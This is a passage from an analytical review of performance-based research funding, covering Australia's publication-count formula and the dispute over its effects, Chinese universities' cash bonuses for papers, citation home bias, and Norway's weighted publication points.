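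The growth in output also started early. According to the Bureau, much of the increase in Australian papers since 1981 came after 1988, when the country's share of world papers began to rise. International collaboration probably contributed. By the early 1990s, more than a fifth of Australian universities' scientific papers had a foreign co-author, nearly double the proportion in 1981. In the Bureau's data, a paper counted for every country with an author on it, so a scientist in Melbourne who joined a project in London could raise Australia's count without adding to the world total.

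The large shift towards low-impact journals came after most of Australia's drop in rank and so cannot explain it, contrary to Butler's argument that the country's relative impact kept falling because its papers appeared in lower-impact journals. Between 1981–85 and 1988–92, the universities' share of each journal quartile barely changed, apart from a 22 per cent rise in the third.

According to Lab Online's summary, citations to Australian work rose in line with publications in the 1990s but did not make up for the decline of the late 1980s. Denmark recovered from its own decline and kept improving for two decades, according to *The effect of the Indonesian higher education evaluation system on conference proceedings* (Purnell, 2019). A weaker version of Butler's claim is therefore still plausible, that the Australian formula slowed a similar recovery by encouraging papers that attracted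 few citations. Testing this would require knowing how Australia would have done without the formula, and comparison countries give only a rough idea because each was changing its own policies.

### The 2017 challenge

Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom (2017) challenged Butler's conclusions most directly, in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?* (*Journal of Informetrics*). They repeated the analysis with a longer run of data and also tried to reconstruct Butler's figures. They concluded that the longer series contradicted the claim that impact had declined, and that even the reconstruction gave it little support. On their account, Australia's share of the world's research and the quality of its research both increased after the new funding system began. If paying for output affected quality at all, they wrote, the effect was "positive and not negative".

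They argued in part that Butler had looked too soon. Academics need time to respond to a rule, journals to publish the results, and other researchers to cite them. A project that began in 1995 might appear in print in 1997 and collect most of its early citations by 2002. Butler's figures stopped in 2000, so they could show where academics were publishing but not how often the later papers would be cited.

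According to Purnell, later studies could also use indicators for individual articles. A journal's quartile describes its average paper, but citations vary so widely within a journal that the average is a poor guide to any one paper. If Australians were sending good work to minor journals, article-level data would show that the work was cited, while a count by quartile would show only the move to weaker journals.

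Some of the disagreement comes from the difference between total and average impact. Suppose a university publishes 60 papers in strong journals, with six citations each, and 40 in weak ones, with two each. It has 440 citations, or 4.4 per paper. If it then publishes 20 per cent more in the strong journals and 75 per cent more in the weak ones, it has 142 papers and 572 citations. Its total impact has risen by 30 per cent, but its average has fallen to about 4.0, even though no individual paper need be worse than before. Observers could therefore disagree about whether a policy with this result had greatly increased the impact of the university's research or diluted it.

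However, van den Besselaar and colleagues held that the average had also risen, so the arithmetic does not settle the dispute. According to Gareev and Peker, van den Besselaar's group credited the policy with giving Australian science a new impulse. This claim has the same weakness as Butler's, because both rest on comparing the years before and after the policy, and many other things changed over the same period.

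### The replies

The journal published comments on the article, written by Butler, Jochen Gläser, Diana Hicks, Ben Martin, and Kaare Aagaard and Jesper Schneider. Butler denied having looked too soon. According to Purnell's summary of the reply, Australian universities knew what was coming and had begun to respond well before the government formally introduced its policies. Butler's 2003 paper offers some support for this. It compared two universities that had adopted different strategies for managing research in the late 1980s, before the national collection began. It also blamed a general "culture of evaluation", which could predate any particular formula.

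But the argument makes the theory much harder to test. If universities could respond in 1988 to a rule that took effect in 1995, almost any change in those years could count as an effect of the rule. Some universities may well have acted early, but two cases are too few to show that this moved the national figures. That would require evidence of a larger or earlier shift at those universities than at the rest.

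Hicks's comment, *What year?*, was about when the policy began. Readers can date its start to the late 1980s, when some universities began to act; to 1993, when the government began collecting data; or to 1995, when it began to pay. The policy could also have begun at a different time on each campus, when the university passed the incentive on to its staff. If it began in 1988, Australia's fall to tenth place looks like a result of the policy, but if it began in 1995, the fall came first and any later recovery counts in the policy's favour.

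Butler also objected to the way van den Besselaar and colleagues had connected low-impact journals with low-quality papers. Butler said that Australian academics had also published more in high-impact journals, but that their output there had grown more slowly than in other journals. This claim about the mix of journals is narrower than the one that made the case famous, because the mix could change without the research getting worse.

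Aagaard and Schneider set out three minimum conditions for saying that a funding policy caused a change. The policy must come before the change, the two must be correlated, and the researcher must rule out other causes. Butler's evidence on journals meets the first two conditions fairly well, since the main shift followed the start of data collection and did not occur in sectors outside the formula. It meets the third less well because the 1988 reorganisation could also have caused the shift. The evidence on citation rank mostly fails the first condition because most of the fall came before the policy. The claim that the policy improved quality meets the first condition, but a national trend cannot rule out other causes.

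Gläser, Hicks, and Aagaard and Schneider all concluded that the available evidence could not support a causal claim in either direction. A later review, *Science of science* (2022), explains that when several things change at once, a researcher needs to trace the link from the national rule to individual decisions, and from those decisions to the national totals. For Australia, the missing evidence would have to show that academics whose departments paid them by the paper chose easier journals or wrote up smaller results, and that there were enough of them to account for the trend.

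Martin (2017), in *When social scientists disagree*, compared the two conclusions and asked how competent researchers could have reached both. According to Gareev and Peker, Martin tried to reconcile the two sides and thought the challengers had somewhat overstated Butler's claims. The challengers' article does attribute to Butler the view that the policy lowered the "total impact" of Australian research compared with other countries, although Butler's ranking measured citations relative to the number of papers.

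Schneider and colleagues had found that Norway, which gave more points for better outlets, avoided the Australian pattern. *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?* (2017), which van den Besselaar and Sandström published in another journal that autumn, argued that this conclusion contradicted the Norwegian study's own evidence. Schneider and colleagues replied that they had not meant to make a causal claim.

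By the end of the exchange, both sides accepted that Australia's output, its share of the world's indexed papers and its presence in high-impact journals had all grown. Both also treated citations as a reasonable guide to the quality of large groups' work, if not of individual papers. They disagreed about whether average impact had fallen or risen compared with other countries, when the policy had started to have an effect, and whether it was responsible.

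Research on Russia suggests that the choice of quality measure may explain part of the disagreement. Gareev and Peker studied Russian regions from 2009 to 2021 and found that regions with more publications per researcher tended to have higher citation impact, up to a point, but a smaller share of papers in top-quartile journals. Whether quality appeared to rise with quantity therefore depended on which measure was used. Russia's incentives were different from Australia's, so the study shows only that the two measures can diverge.

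### Longer records, more journals and a new evaluation

A longer series allows time for citations to arrive, which was the challengers' main advantage over Butler, but it also includes more changes unrelated to the formula, such as the growth of the database. *An Australian "productivity boom"?* (Harzing, 2018) examined a report by a group of Australian universities that national output had more than doubled between 2006 and 2016 while the number of academics had grown by only a third. Web of Science had added 700 regional journals in 2008 alone, including 52 from Australia, more than from any other country. An Australian academic who had published in one of those 52 journals every year for a decade would suddenly have appeared more productive.

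The effect of adding regional journals to the database on a country's citation impact is harder to predict. Papers in these journals usually attract few citations, so including them tends to lower the country's average. But the database also starts to count the references in those papers, many of which are to other work from the same country, and this raises the country's citations. A researcher can avoid both problems by following a fixed set of journals, but this leaves out any new outlets to which academics have moved.

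Harzing compared Australia with about 30 other countries over two periods, 1994–2004 and 2008–2018. Australia's publications increased by 147 per cent, but output grew at similar rates in Spain, Norway, Denmark and several other Western countries. Australia ranked 11th for publications and 17th for citations per paper in both periods. The ranking does not adjust for differences between fields, and it starts after the fall that Butler described. Even so, it shows little sign that Australia continued to lose ground in citations after the mid-1990s, or that it gained much.

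The government planned to introduce a Research Quality Framework in 2008, with expert panels judging groups of researchers. A new government cancelled it and created Excellence in Research for Australia (ERA), which the Australian Research Council ran in 2010, 2012, 2015 and 2018. Committees rated each field at each university on a five-point scale against a world standard, using citation analysis in most of the sciences and peer review in much of the humanities and social sciences. ERA gave universities a strong reason to care how often others cited their work, although the government kept publication counts in the funding formula until 2017.

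ERA created its own incentives. For the 2010 round, the council ranked academic journals in four tiers, from A* down to C. *An evaluation of the Australian Research Council's journal ranking* (2010) examined the list. The government dropped the tiers in 2011 after learning that research managers were setting staff targets for publishing in the top two. Managers could ignore where a paper appeared under the old formula, but the tiers meant that an academic with a good paper for a specialist or local journal might have to send it elsewhere.

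Any improvement in Australian citation impact from the late 2000s could therefore be a response to ERA, in which case it would not be evidence for paying by the paper. If universities prepare for a new policy years ahead, as Butler argues, some were probably adjusting to the Research Quality Framework by the middle of the decade. The first papers that the 1995 formula could have encouraged were still collecting citations in the early 2000s, which leaves only a few years in which to separate the formula's effect on citations from that of the system that followed.

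## China's cash bonuses for papers, 1990 to 2020

Chinese universities paid authors directly in cash for publications, and a few payments were worth many years' salary. Australia's formula, by contrast, paid universities, and only some of the money reached authors. Each Chinese university, rather than the national government, set the rules for its bonuses, under pressure from rankings and national programmes that rewarded it for publishing in international journals.

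### From one physics department to the whole country

The physics department at Nanjing University began paying bonuses for papers around 1990, according to *Publish or impoverish* (Quan, Chen and Shu, 2017). An author received $25 for a paper in a journal indexed by Web of Science, and $60 to $120 by the mid-1990s. Nanjing was also the first Chinese university to evaluate research by counting such papers, and in the 1990s it published more of them than any other Chinese university for seven years running. Other universities copied both practices. By 2017, Quan and colleagues wrote, every university and research institution in China had its own bonus policy.

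The way the government distributed money gave universities good reason to copy Nanjing. Project 211, launched in 1995, aimed to build about 100 world-class universities, and Project 985, announced in 1998, gave extra money to 39 of them. The number of international publications was a key requirement for admission, as Shu, Liu and Larivière (2022) explain in *China's Research Evaluation Reform*. The universities in Project 211 came to hold 70 per cent of national research funding, and in 2015 their average budget was $113 million, against $9.3 million for the rest. A researcher quoted by China Daily said that papers in top journals also improve a university's reputation, which helps it attract students and government funds.

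Many Chinese scholars supported publication counts because they considered peer review worse. They thought personal connections and seniority influenced reviewers, while the same rule applied to everyone under a count. This is a reasonable argument for using counts in evaluation, but not for universities also paying cash for each paper. Payments continued until the government banned them in 2020.

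### Four ways to set the price

Universities usually kept their bonus rules in internal documents, and some made them confidential to avoid competition from other universities. Quan and colleagues found 168 policies from 100 universities, issued between 1999 and 2016, mostly by searching university websites. They grouped China's 1,236 universities by region and status but had to use whatever documents they could find in each group. Their sample includes 25 of the 39 universities in Project 985 but only 42 of the 1,124 ordinary universities outside Projects 985 and 211. Those 42 published more than twice as many international papers as the average ordinary university, so the results may not hold for weaker ones. The study covers only the natural sciences, engineering and medicine.

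| Payment rule | Policies using it | How the university set the price |
|---|---|---|
| Flat price | 31 | The same sum for every indexed paper |
| Impact factor | 49 | More for journals with a higher impact factor, sometimes in direct proportion |
| Journal quartile | 99 | More for journals with a higher rank in their field |
| Citations | 15 | A reward based on citations, often for passing a threshold |

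The numbers add up to more than 168 because some universities combined rules. Most universities used unequal "quartiles" from a Chinese Academy of Sciences list, which put the top 5 per cent of journals in each field in the first, the next 15 per cent in the second, the next 30 per cent in the third and the bottom half in the fourth.

A flat bonus per paper gives authors no financial reason to aim higher than the easiest indexed journal. A bonus based on impact factor gives them one, but it favours fields in which papers collect many citations. *PLOS One*, which publishes research from all the sciences, had a five-year impact factor of 3.5, while *JASIST*, a leading journal in information science, had 2.8. A bonus proportional to impact factor would therefore pay more for a paper in *PLOS One*. The Academy's list instead placed *JASIST* in the first group and *PLOS One* in the third. Bonuses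 for reaching a citation threshold avoid judging a paper by its journal, but they give authors a reason to cite their own papers when those are just short of the threshold.

Until the early 2000s, universities commonly paid a flat price per paper or set the bonus by the journal's impact factor. From 2005 they increasingly used journal quartiles, which became the dominant rule from 2013. Ordinary universities issued 60 per cent of the flat-price policies, while universities in the two elite projects issued 14 of the 15 policies that based bonuses on citations.

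Most of the policies, 118 of the 168, paid only the first author. They therefore gave researchers less reason to add names to a paper than the British exercise of 2001 may have done. But they gave two collaborators a reason to write two papers, with each as first author of one.

### What a paper was worth

Payments ranged from $30 to $165,000. The averages below are for a first author, and the yearly averages come from 40 universities that had a policy in force from 2008.

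| Journal | All, 2008 | All, 2016 | Project 985 universities, 2016 | Ordinary universities, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nature* or *Science* | $26,212 | $43,783 | $38,846 | $63,187 |
| *PNAS* | $3,156 | $3,513 | $2,704 | $5,488 |
| *JASIST* | $1,737 | $2,488 | $1,465 | $3,902 |
| *PLOS One* | $1,096 | $984 | $401 | $1,661 |
| *LIBRI* (bottom half of its field) | $650 | $484 | $216 | $642 |

Ordinary universities paid larger bonuses per paper than richer ones. Quan and colleagues, who had not expected this, suggest that ordinary universities had a greater need for papers of every kind. The bonuses were also more affordable than they look, because an ordinary university published an average of only 136 international papers in 2014, compared with 2,896 at a Project 985 university.

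In 2008 an author needed about five papers in *LIBRI*, a minor library science journal, to match the bonus for one in *PNAS*, and about 40 to match the bonus for one in *Nature*. By 2016 it took seven to match *PNAS* and 90 to match *Nature*. The gap grew more at Zhejiang University, which in 2002 paid $6,000 for a *Nature* paper and $525 for one in *LIBRI*, a ratio of about 11 to one. By 2015 it paid $45,000 for a *Nature* paper and nothing for one in *LIBRI*.

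Such ratios favour ambitious research only if minor papers take long enough to write. Suppose a two-year project has a one-in-ten chance of appearing in *Nature* and will otherwise appear in *PNAS*. At the 2016 averages, the expected bonus is about $7,500. A researcher who instead wrote a minor paper every month would earn about $11,600 over the same two years, with much less risk. If each minor paper took two months, the total would be $5,800 and the ambitious project would pay better. Bonuses therefore rewarded quantity most in fields where a researcher could produce many publishable results quickly.

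The bonuses were large compared with academic pay. Quan and colleagues put the average professor's salary at about $8,600 a year and a newly hired professor's basic salary at about $3,100. Bonuses for seven papers in *LIBRI* would have more than doubled the new professor's basic pay, and an average *Nature* bonus was worth five years of the average professor's salary. The comparison is rough. It makes the bonuses look too large because the salaries come from a 2012 book and pay had probably risen by 2016. It also makes them look too small because the salaries are adjusted for China's lower prices and the bonuses are not. Nautilus' *Fame Is Fortune in Sino Science* cites a 2004 survey in which 43 per cent of researchers said performance-linked pay made up more than half of their income.

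A few awards were far above the range in the sample. Fei Shu, who co-wrote the study, wrote in *Nature's comment on 2M USD for a Cell paper* that a research team at Sichuan Agricultural University had received about $2 million.

### 279 papers in one journal

Between 2004 and 2009, a professor at Heilongjiang University named Gao published 279 papers, about one a week, in a single journal, *Acta Crystallographica Section E*. Gao received more than half of the cash bonuses the university paid in those years. Quan and colleagues, who take the case from a 2010 newspaper report, say that Gao's research consisted only of finding new crystal structures in the laboratory and reporting them to that journal.

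This was profitable because each paper earned a fixed sum, with no limit on the number of papers. The same rate for every journal would have suited Gao best, since a short report of one structure would have earned as much as a paper in *Nature*. Quan and colleagues do not state which rule Heilongjiang used. A rule based on impact factor or quartile could also have produced the result if it paid something for journals of that rank, while a rule based on citations would have paid only if enough other papers cited the reports. At $650 each, the 2008 average for *LIBRI*, 279 papers would have earned about $181,000, as much as seven papers in *Nature*.

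Gao was not obviously gaming the system. The journal existed to publish reports of new structures and printed several thousand structures a year. Each new structure is also a separate result, so publishing 279 of them differs from splitting one study into 279 parts. Quan and colleagues object that the bonus drew Gao away from long-term projects, which would have brought in fewer awards. This is plausible but depends on what Gao would have done without the money.

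Another case in the same journal is easier to classify as fraud. The journal's *Editorial* (2010) reported that two groups at a different institution, Jinggangshan University, had falsified at least 70 structures, mostly in papers from 2007. They took genuine measurements of a known compound, replaced one or more atoms (copper with zinc, for example), slightly altered the dimensions of the crystal and reported a new compound. They used one set of measurements for 18 supposedly original structures. A crystallographer testing the journal's checking software on back issues noticed implausible distances between atoms. A program that compared the data files then showed that supposedly different structures used identical data. *Editorial* gives no motive, so the case shows how easily someone could manufacture papers, but not that bonuses were the reason.

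### Did the bonuses increase output?

China's papers in Web of Science rose from 13,134 in 1995 to 232,070 in 2013, nearly an 18-fold increase. Quan and colleagues call the bonus policy successful because of this growth, but acknowledge that they did not investigate whether bonuses and publication numbers were correlated. The Chinese case studies they cite found that payments could raise motivation and productivity, but these studies looked at individual institutions and cannot show how much of the national growth came from bonuses.

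Research spending is an alternative explanation for the growth in papers. It rose 34-fold over the same period, from $5.2 billion to $177.7 billion, so the number of papers per dollar roughly halved. This ratio is a poor measure of productivity because the spending figures are not adjusted for inflation and include the budgets of companies, which often have little reason to publish. Even so, the national totals show no obvious growth in papers beyond the growth in spending that bonuses might explain.

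Universities also required indexed papers for doctoral degrees, hiring and promotion, and often set researchers high publication quotas, according to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *The End of Publish or Perish?*. Scientific American's *Low Quality Studies Belie Hype about Research Boom in China*, which draws on interviews with 19 young researchers and scientists, reports that researchers had little hope of a tenured post at a top university unless they published at least half a dozen indexed papers and won a national grant in their first five years. At the 2016 bonus rate for *LIBRI*, six papers would have earned about $2,900, which mattered much less than the job. Bonuses probably influenced professors like Gao more, since they had fewer promotions to seek.

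Some of the growth also came from a change in where researchers published. The number of papers in China's main database of domestic journals began to fall in 2010, and by 2019 Chinese researchers were publishing more papers internationally than at home, according to Shu and colleagues. In a few disciplines, including crystallography, they had abandoned Chinese journals. Switching to international journals earned researchers a bonus without adding any research, and similar switching may also have inflated the Australian count.

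A better test would use changes in the bonuses. Zhejiang University had stopped paying for several lower-ranked journals by 2010, while some ordinary universities raised their payments for such journals. If bonuses drove output, the number of papers in those journals should have fallen at Zhejiang compared with similar universities that kept paying, and risen at universities that raised their payments. Researchers would still need to separate the effect of bonuses from that of promotion rules, which a university might have changed at the same time.

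### Misconduct and retractions

A bonus makes a fraudulent paper more profitable, and reports of plagiarism, ghostwriting and fake peer review in China increased as the payments spread. Quan and colleagues found that published corrections to papers by Chinese authors rose from 2 in 1996 to 1,234 in 2016. Corrections increased far faster than papers did, but this is weak evidence of misconduct because honest authors also correct their mistakes.

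Retractions are a better measure, though they too can result from honest error. Shu and colleagues found that China's share of the world's retractions had exceeded its share of the world's papers since 2004. In 2020 China had 490 of 2,061 retractions, or 24 per cent, and published almost a quarter of the scientific literature. Comparing retractions with papers from the same year understates the problem, because journals often retract papers years after publication, and China's share of papers was lower in earlier years.

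None of these figures separates the effect of bonuses from that of pressure to win promotion. Hospital doctors often featured in scandals over "paper mills" (businesses that sell manuscripts or authorship), and they needed publications for their careers with or without a bonus. Comparing retraction rates at universities that paid high and low bonuses would be more informative than a national total, especially since ordinary universities paid the most per paper.

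### Citations from inside China

China's citation totals have also risen sharply, but an unusually large share of them comes from within China. In *Paper tiger?*, Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025) examined 3.75 million articles published from 2000 to 2021 in 461 leading English-language journals, and the 202 million citations to them. They used fractional counting, dividing each paper among countries according to its authors' addresses.

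By this method, China's inwardness was 57.2 per cent, against 37.1 per cent for the United States. Some of this is a matter of size, since a country that writes many papers has many potential citers. Qiu and colleagues therefore subtracted each country's share of the world's publications, which is the share of citations it would receive from itself if nationality made no difference. They call the remainder home bias:

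home bias = share of a country's citations that come from home − its share of world publications

China's publication share on this measure was about 14.9 per cent, so its home bias was 57.2 − 14.9 = 42.3 percentage points. The bias was 23.2 points for both Iran and India and 15.9 for the United States. China had the largest bias in 18 of 20 fields, and adjusting for distance and language made little difference. China's home bias in trade, calculated in a similar way, was among the lowest.

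The researchers then discounted home citations above the expected level. This lowered China's total from 16.9 million to about 9.8 million and its rank from second to fourth, behind the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. The working paper by Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2024), also called *Paper Tiger?*, gave the same adjusted rank.

This adjustment counts every citation above the benchmark as excess, although researchers can have legitimate reasons to cite domestic work. For example, Chinese researchers may concentrate on particular topics within a field and so cite others who work on them. However, Qiu and colleagues found that in countries with a strong home bias, domestic citations were less likely than foreign ones to come from papers on a related topic. They mention that Chinese researchers may cite colleagues and senior figures who could later judge their grants or promotions,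 but they did not test this.

Neglect abroad could also raise the domestic share of a paper's citations. An earlier study of chemistry, *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?* (Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, 2022), found that Chinese papers received half as many citations from the United States as papers from other countries, before adjusting for differences between the papers. If a paper deserves 10 citations from home and 20 from abroad but foreign researchers cite it only 10 times, its domestic share rises from a third to a half, even though all the domestic citations are deserved. Discounting them would then penalise the paper a second time.

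The cash bonuses probably did not directly cause the home bias. Quan and colleagues found few policies that paid for citations, and China's home bias was already 28.5 percentage points for papers published in 2000, when most bonuses were either a flat amount or based on the journal's impact factor. The bias kept growing over the next two decades, as citation-based indicators became more important in university rankings and the elite programmes.

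## The Nordic indicators that weight publications by outlet

The Norwegian Association of Higher Education Institutions designed a publication indicator in 2003 and 2004, soon after Butler argued that Australia's flat payment pushed academics towards weaker journals. According to Schneider's *Publications or Citations*, the designers knew the Australian evidence well and wanted to stop researchers from publishing more with less effort. They also wanted more research and more international publishing, because Norway's citation impact was considerably lower than Denmark's.

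The indicator awards publication points based on the type of publication and the standing of the journal or book publisher. The government introduced the funding model in 2005 and first used the points to redistribute money between universities in 2006. Hospitals and research institutes joined the system two years later. Denmark and Finland then adapted it for their own universities.

### A complete national list

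Norway built its own database of all scholarly publications, whereas Australia's audit rules favoured journals in the commercial citation database. Sivertsen (2012), in *Experiences with a bibliometric indicator for performance-based funding of research institutions*, illustrated the problem with relying on commercial coverage, which included an Austrian political science journal but not its sociology counterpart, and a Swedish sociology journal but not its political science counterpart. By 2012 Norway's register listed 22,000 journals and series and 1,200 book publishers.

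To earn points, a publication must present new insight in a form that other researchers can check or use, and must appear in a peer-reviewed outlet that its likely readers can obtain. Sikt, the agency that runs the database, sets out the current rules in *Reporting instructions (NVI)*. At least one expert with no ties to the author or publisher must review the manuscript. A journal doesn't qualify if authors from one institution write more than two-thirds of its contents. Editorials, debate pieces and book reviews earn no points, and a university can report the same work only once. Sikt checks a random sample of records, and a committee settles disputes between institutions.

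Universities can also inspect one another's records, and they have a reason to, because they compete for a fixed sum and a false entry at one university takes money from the rest. But each university decides whether its own publications contain new research, and its rivals are unlikely to challenge thousands of weak but genuine papers.

The sum at stake is about 2 per cent of the sector's total funding. In *JUFO in an international context*, a presentation about the Finnish system, Sivertsen argues that indicators with little money attached give universities useful information, while those with a lot attached lead to "power games and lobbying" and a focus on raising scores.

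### Points for papers and books

Panels of scholars in each field sort outlets into two levels. Level 1 includes every approved outlet. Level 2 is for the most prestigious international ones, which together may publish no more than about a fifth of the field's literature. *Publication points and the Norwegian funding model*, a guide from the University of South-Eastern Norway library, lists the weights, which have not changed since the model began.

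| Publication | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Journal article | 1 | 3 |
| Chapter in an edited book | 0.7 | 1 |
| Book | 5 | 8 |

Suppose a research group at one university could publish its results as one paper in a level 2 journal or as two papers in level 1 journals. The single paper earns 3 points and the pair earns 2, so the weights favour the single paper. Under Australia's formula, the pair would have earned twice as much as the single paper. But if the group has a probability *p* of acceptance at level 2, and can otherwise publish the paper in a level 1 journal, the single paper earns 1 + 2*p* points on average. This is more than 2 only if *p* is above one half, so researchers who doubt that a level 2 journal will accept their work can still expect more points from splitting it.

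Splitting a book into articles can also earn more points. A level 1 book with eight chapters of original research earns 5 points, whereas the same chapters would earn 8 as level 1 articles. Within level 1, which holds most of the literature, an article in the best journal earns no more than one in the worst.

The cap applies to the list of outlets, so it does not limit how much of their work Norwegians can publish at level 2. It makes it harder for a field to raise its income by persuading its panel to promote more journals, because a panel that promotes one journal may have to demote another.

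### Sharing a paper between universities

Under the original rule, a university received a share of a paper's points in proportion to its share of the authors:

points = weight × (the university's author shares ÷ all author shares)

An author share is one combination of an author and an institution, so an author who lists two institutions counts as two shares. Dividing credit by these shares gave universities a reason to avoid honorary authors from elsewhere, because each outside author reduced the university's points, including those who had done real work. *Science of science* cites a 2016 study by Bloch and Schneider that concluded that the division of credit might not properly reward collaboration.

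The rule also treated fields unequally. Aagaard, Bloch and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluation of the Norwegian Publication Indicator*, found that an average humanities professor earned about two and a half times as many points as an average professor of medicine. They thought this was mainly because points were divided by the number of authors, and medical papers usually have many.

For work published from 2015, the national committee therefore changed the formula:

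points = weight × √(the university's author shares ÷ all author shares) × 1.3 if a foreign institution took part

The committee chose the square root because it gave similar totals across fields. Sivertsen had simulated the points of nearly 15,000 researchers, and *Counting methods introduced into the bibliometric research literature 1970-2018* (2020) quotes Sivertsen's later explanation that the fields balanced at the square root. The square root does not estimate how much each co-author contributes. The committee also welcomed the new formula because it was harder to apply to individuals, according to Cristin's *Calculation of points for academic publications*.

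The table shows what a university earns from a level 2 article that began with two of its own researchers as the only authors.

| Authors | Original formula | Revised formula |
|---|---|---|
| The two researchers only | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| With one author from another Norwegian university | 2.00 | 2.45 |
| With one author from abroad instead | 2.00 | 3.18 |
| With one author from abroad and a third local colleague | 2.25 | 3.38 |

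Adding a foreign co-author used to reduce the university's points by a third but now raises them by 6 per cent. A university gains from adding foreign authors as long as it keeps more than 59 per cent of the author shares, because 1.3 times the square root of 0.59 is about 1. If one of the two researchers listed a second address abroad, the effect would be the same as adding a foreign co-author.

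Hospitals had a much stronger incentive of this kind before the revision. Their points for international work were multiplied by 2.5, so adding a foreign third author would have raised a hospital's points for a paper by 67 per cent.

Norwegian universities can also gain by exchanging authorships. If two researchers at different universities each write a level 1 article alone, each university earns 1 point. If each researcher adds the other as a co-author, each university has a half share in both articles. The original formula would still have given each university 1 point, but the revised one gives each 1.41. Total funding stays the same, so universities that don't exchange authorships lose funding to those that do.

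*The new Norwegian incentive system for publication: from bad to worse* (2016) criticised the revision on these grounds, arguing that institutions gain by adding authors, and gain more when the paper already has many. This is too generous to the original formula, which also rewarded universities for adding their own staff to shared papers. If a university had one of a paper's four authors and added another of its own, its points would rise by 60 per cent under the old formula and 26 per cent under the new one. The revision's new effect was to let two universities gain together. Cristin says the new formula still discourages unreasonable author lists, but this is true only when a university's share falls far enough to outweigh any international bonus.

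Author addresses caused conflict even before the revision. Haugen, in *Where does the author belong?*, describes how the University of Oslo began to require its address on papers by doctoral students whom other institutions paid and supervised. The university may have wanted the points, but it may also have wanted recognition for running the doctoral programme. Worries about such practices led the national association to adopt guidelines in April 2011. The present rules allow an address only if the institution made a necessary or significant contribution, which is hard for outsiders to judge.

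### Which kinds of gaming remain

| Rule | What it discourages | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Open national database | Invented or duplicate records | Weak papers that meet the definition |
| Peer review by an outsider | Publishing without any check | Journals with hasty or superficial review |
| Two-thirds limit on one institution | A university's own journal | A journal that two universities fill between them |
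| Three points for level 2 articles | Replacing one top paper with two ordinary ones | Three ordinary papers, or the easiest level 1 journal |
| Cap on level 2 | Promoting every journal in a field | Lobbying over which journals to promote |
| Division of credit | Honorary authors from other universities, until 2015 | Extra local authors on shared papers |

Norway's points do not depend on citations, so self-citation and citation clubs do not directly earn a university any points. They might still help a journal reach level 2, because the panels that choose level 2 journals look at citation indicators. Ignoring citations also means that a paper nobody reads earns as many points as an influential one in the same journal.

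### What the Aarhus evaluation found

The national association commissioned the 2014 evaluation from a research centre at Aarhus University in Denmark. Aagaard and colleagues analysed publications and citations, surveyed researchers and managers, and studied four institutions in detail. They sent the main questionnaire to nearly 10,000 researchers, and about a third replied.

Norway's publication points rose by 82 per cent between 2004 and 2012, and its papers in Web of Science by 69 per cent. The growth in Web of Science papers had begun before the indicator was introduced, and research funding had also risen sharply. But points grew faster than resources, and Aagaard and colleagues concluded that the indicator had probably contributed to the increase.

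Much of the growth came from people who had previously published little or nothing. The number of researchers with at least one publication in a year almost tripled, while research staff increased by about 21 per cent from 2005 to 2012. Large universities lost some of their share of the points to smaller institutions. These changes could mean that the incentive had the most effect where publishing had not been a priority, but they could also reflect better record-keeping, since universities were still new to the national database in 2004. The evaluation's summary figures are also hard to reconcile. Total points rose by 82 per cent and points per publishing researcher fell by 9 per cent, which implies that the number of publishing researchers about doubled rather than almost tripled.

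The money does not explain the growth well either. The value of each point fell significantly as the total number of points rose, yet output kept growing at a fairly steady rate. Researchers may have responded more to local targets and reputation than to the payment, or other causes may have driven much of the growth.

Among those who published, the average number of publications rose by 20 per cent at level 1 and by 10 per cent at level 2. If level 2 had accounted for 20 per cent of their publications at the start, its share would have fallen to just under 19 per cent. Aagaard and colleagues described the choice of journals as fairly stable. Norway's citation impact also stayed about the same, and was relatively low by international standards. The team concluded that the indicator had probably produced more research but not better research, at least as measured by citations. They added that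 the designers had introduced the levels mainly to prevent harm.

The evaluation found no evidence of salami slicing. However, in ScienceNordic's *Quantity outpaces quality in Norwegian research*, Hessen, a professor at the University of Oslo, said that researchers "opt for the 'least publishable unit'" and partly blamed incentive schemes. Both could be right, because Aagaard and colleagues looked for changes large enough to appear in national trends and accepted that individual examples of undesirable behaviour existed. Hessen's remark is an informed opinion about colleagues and doesn't show how many split their papers.

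In the humanities and social sciences, the share of publications in Norwegian declined moderately, although their number grew. This was partly what the government had wanted.

### Points on individuals

The designers had warned in 2004 that no one could judge a researcher, or even a single publication, by the level of the outlet. Aagaard and colleagues found that many institutions did so anyway. Some set targets for each researcher, published comparisons of points or used points to allocate research resources. The practice was strongest in the humanities and social sciences. In a 2012 presentation, Sivertsen illustrated the indicator's effect on a department by showing a poster in the toilets of a linguistics centre at the University of Tromsø.

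Financial incentives usually weakened as the money passed down through an institution, but monitoring and targets still put strong pressure on individuals. Aagaard and colleagues thought this pressure was hard to prevent because the indicator was so simple that anyone could work out a colleague's score. They found little sign that the indicator had distorted national publishing patterns. They were more worried about working conditions and job satisfaction, and about younger researchers, who might adapt to the incentives more than established ones.

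Many researchers and managers also distrusted the way panels assigned outlets to levels, which they considered opaque and sometimes open to special interests. The evaluation could not establish whether the problem was widespread. Many respondents wanted a third level, some to reward the most prestigious journals and others to reward textbooks and reports that earned no points. Aagaard and colleagues advised against it because another boundary would mean more disputes over where journals belonged.

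### The comparison with Australia

In 2016 Schneider and colleagues, three of the researchers behind the Aarhus evaluation, compared Norway with Australia. They examined publications, journals, citation impact, individual output and research spending. Norway's output had risen while its citation impact stayed stable, and they found no sign that researchers had deliberately moved to the lowest-impact journals. They concluded that Norway's weighted counts had led to a different experience from Australia's unweighted ones.

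In *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?*, Van den Besselaar and Sandström objected that the article's own evidence contradicted this conclusion. Their objection makes more sense given their view that the average impact of Australian papers had risen. If they were right, Australia improved without considering quality while Norway, which weighted for it, did not, and Norway's levels look unnecessary. If Butler was right, Norway avoided a decline that Australia suffered.

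The comparison therefore depends on a disputed account of Australia, and it would be weak even if that account were undisputed. The two policies began about ten years apart, in countries with different trends in research funding. Norway's citation impact was also low at the start, so it had less room to fall. Its impact stayed stable, but that could equally be because the levels prevented harm or because there would have been none without them.

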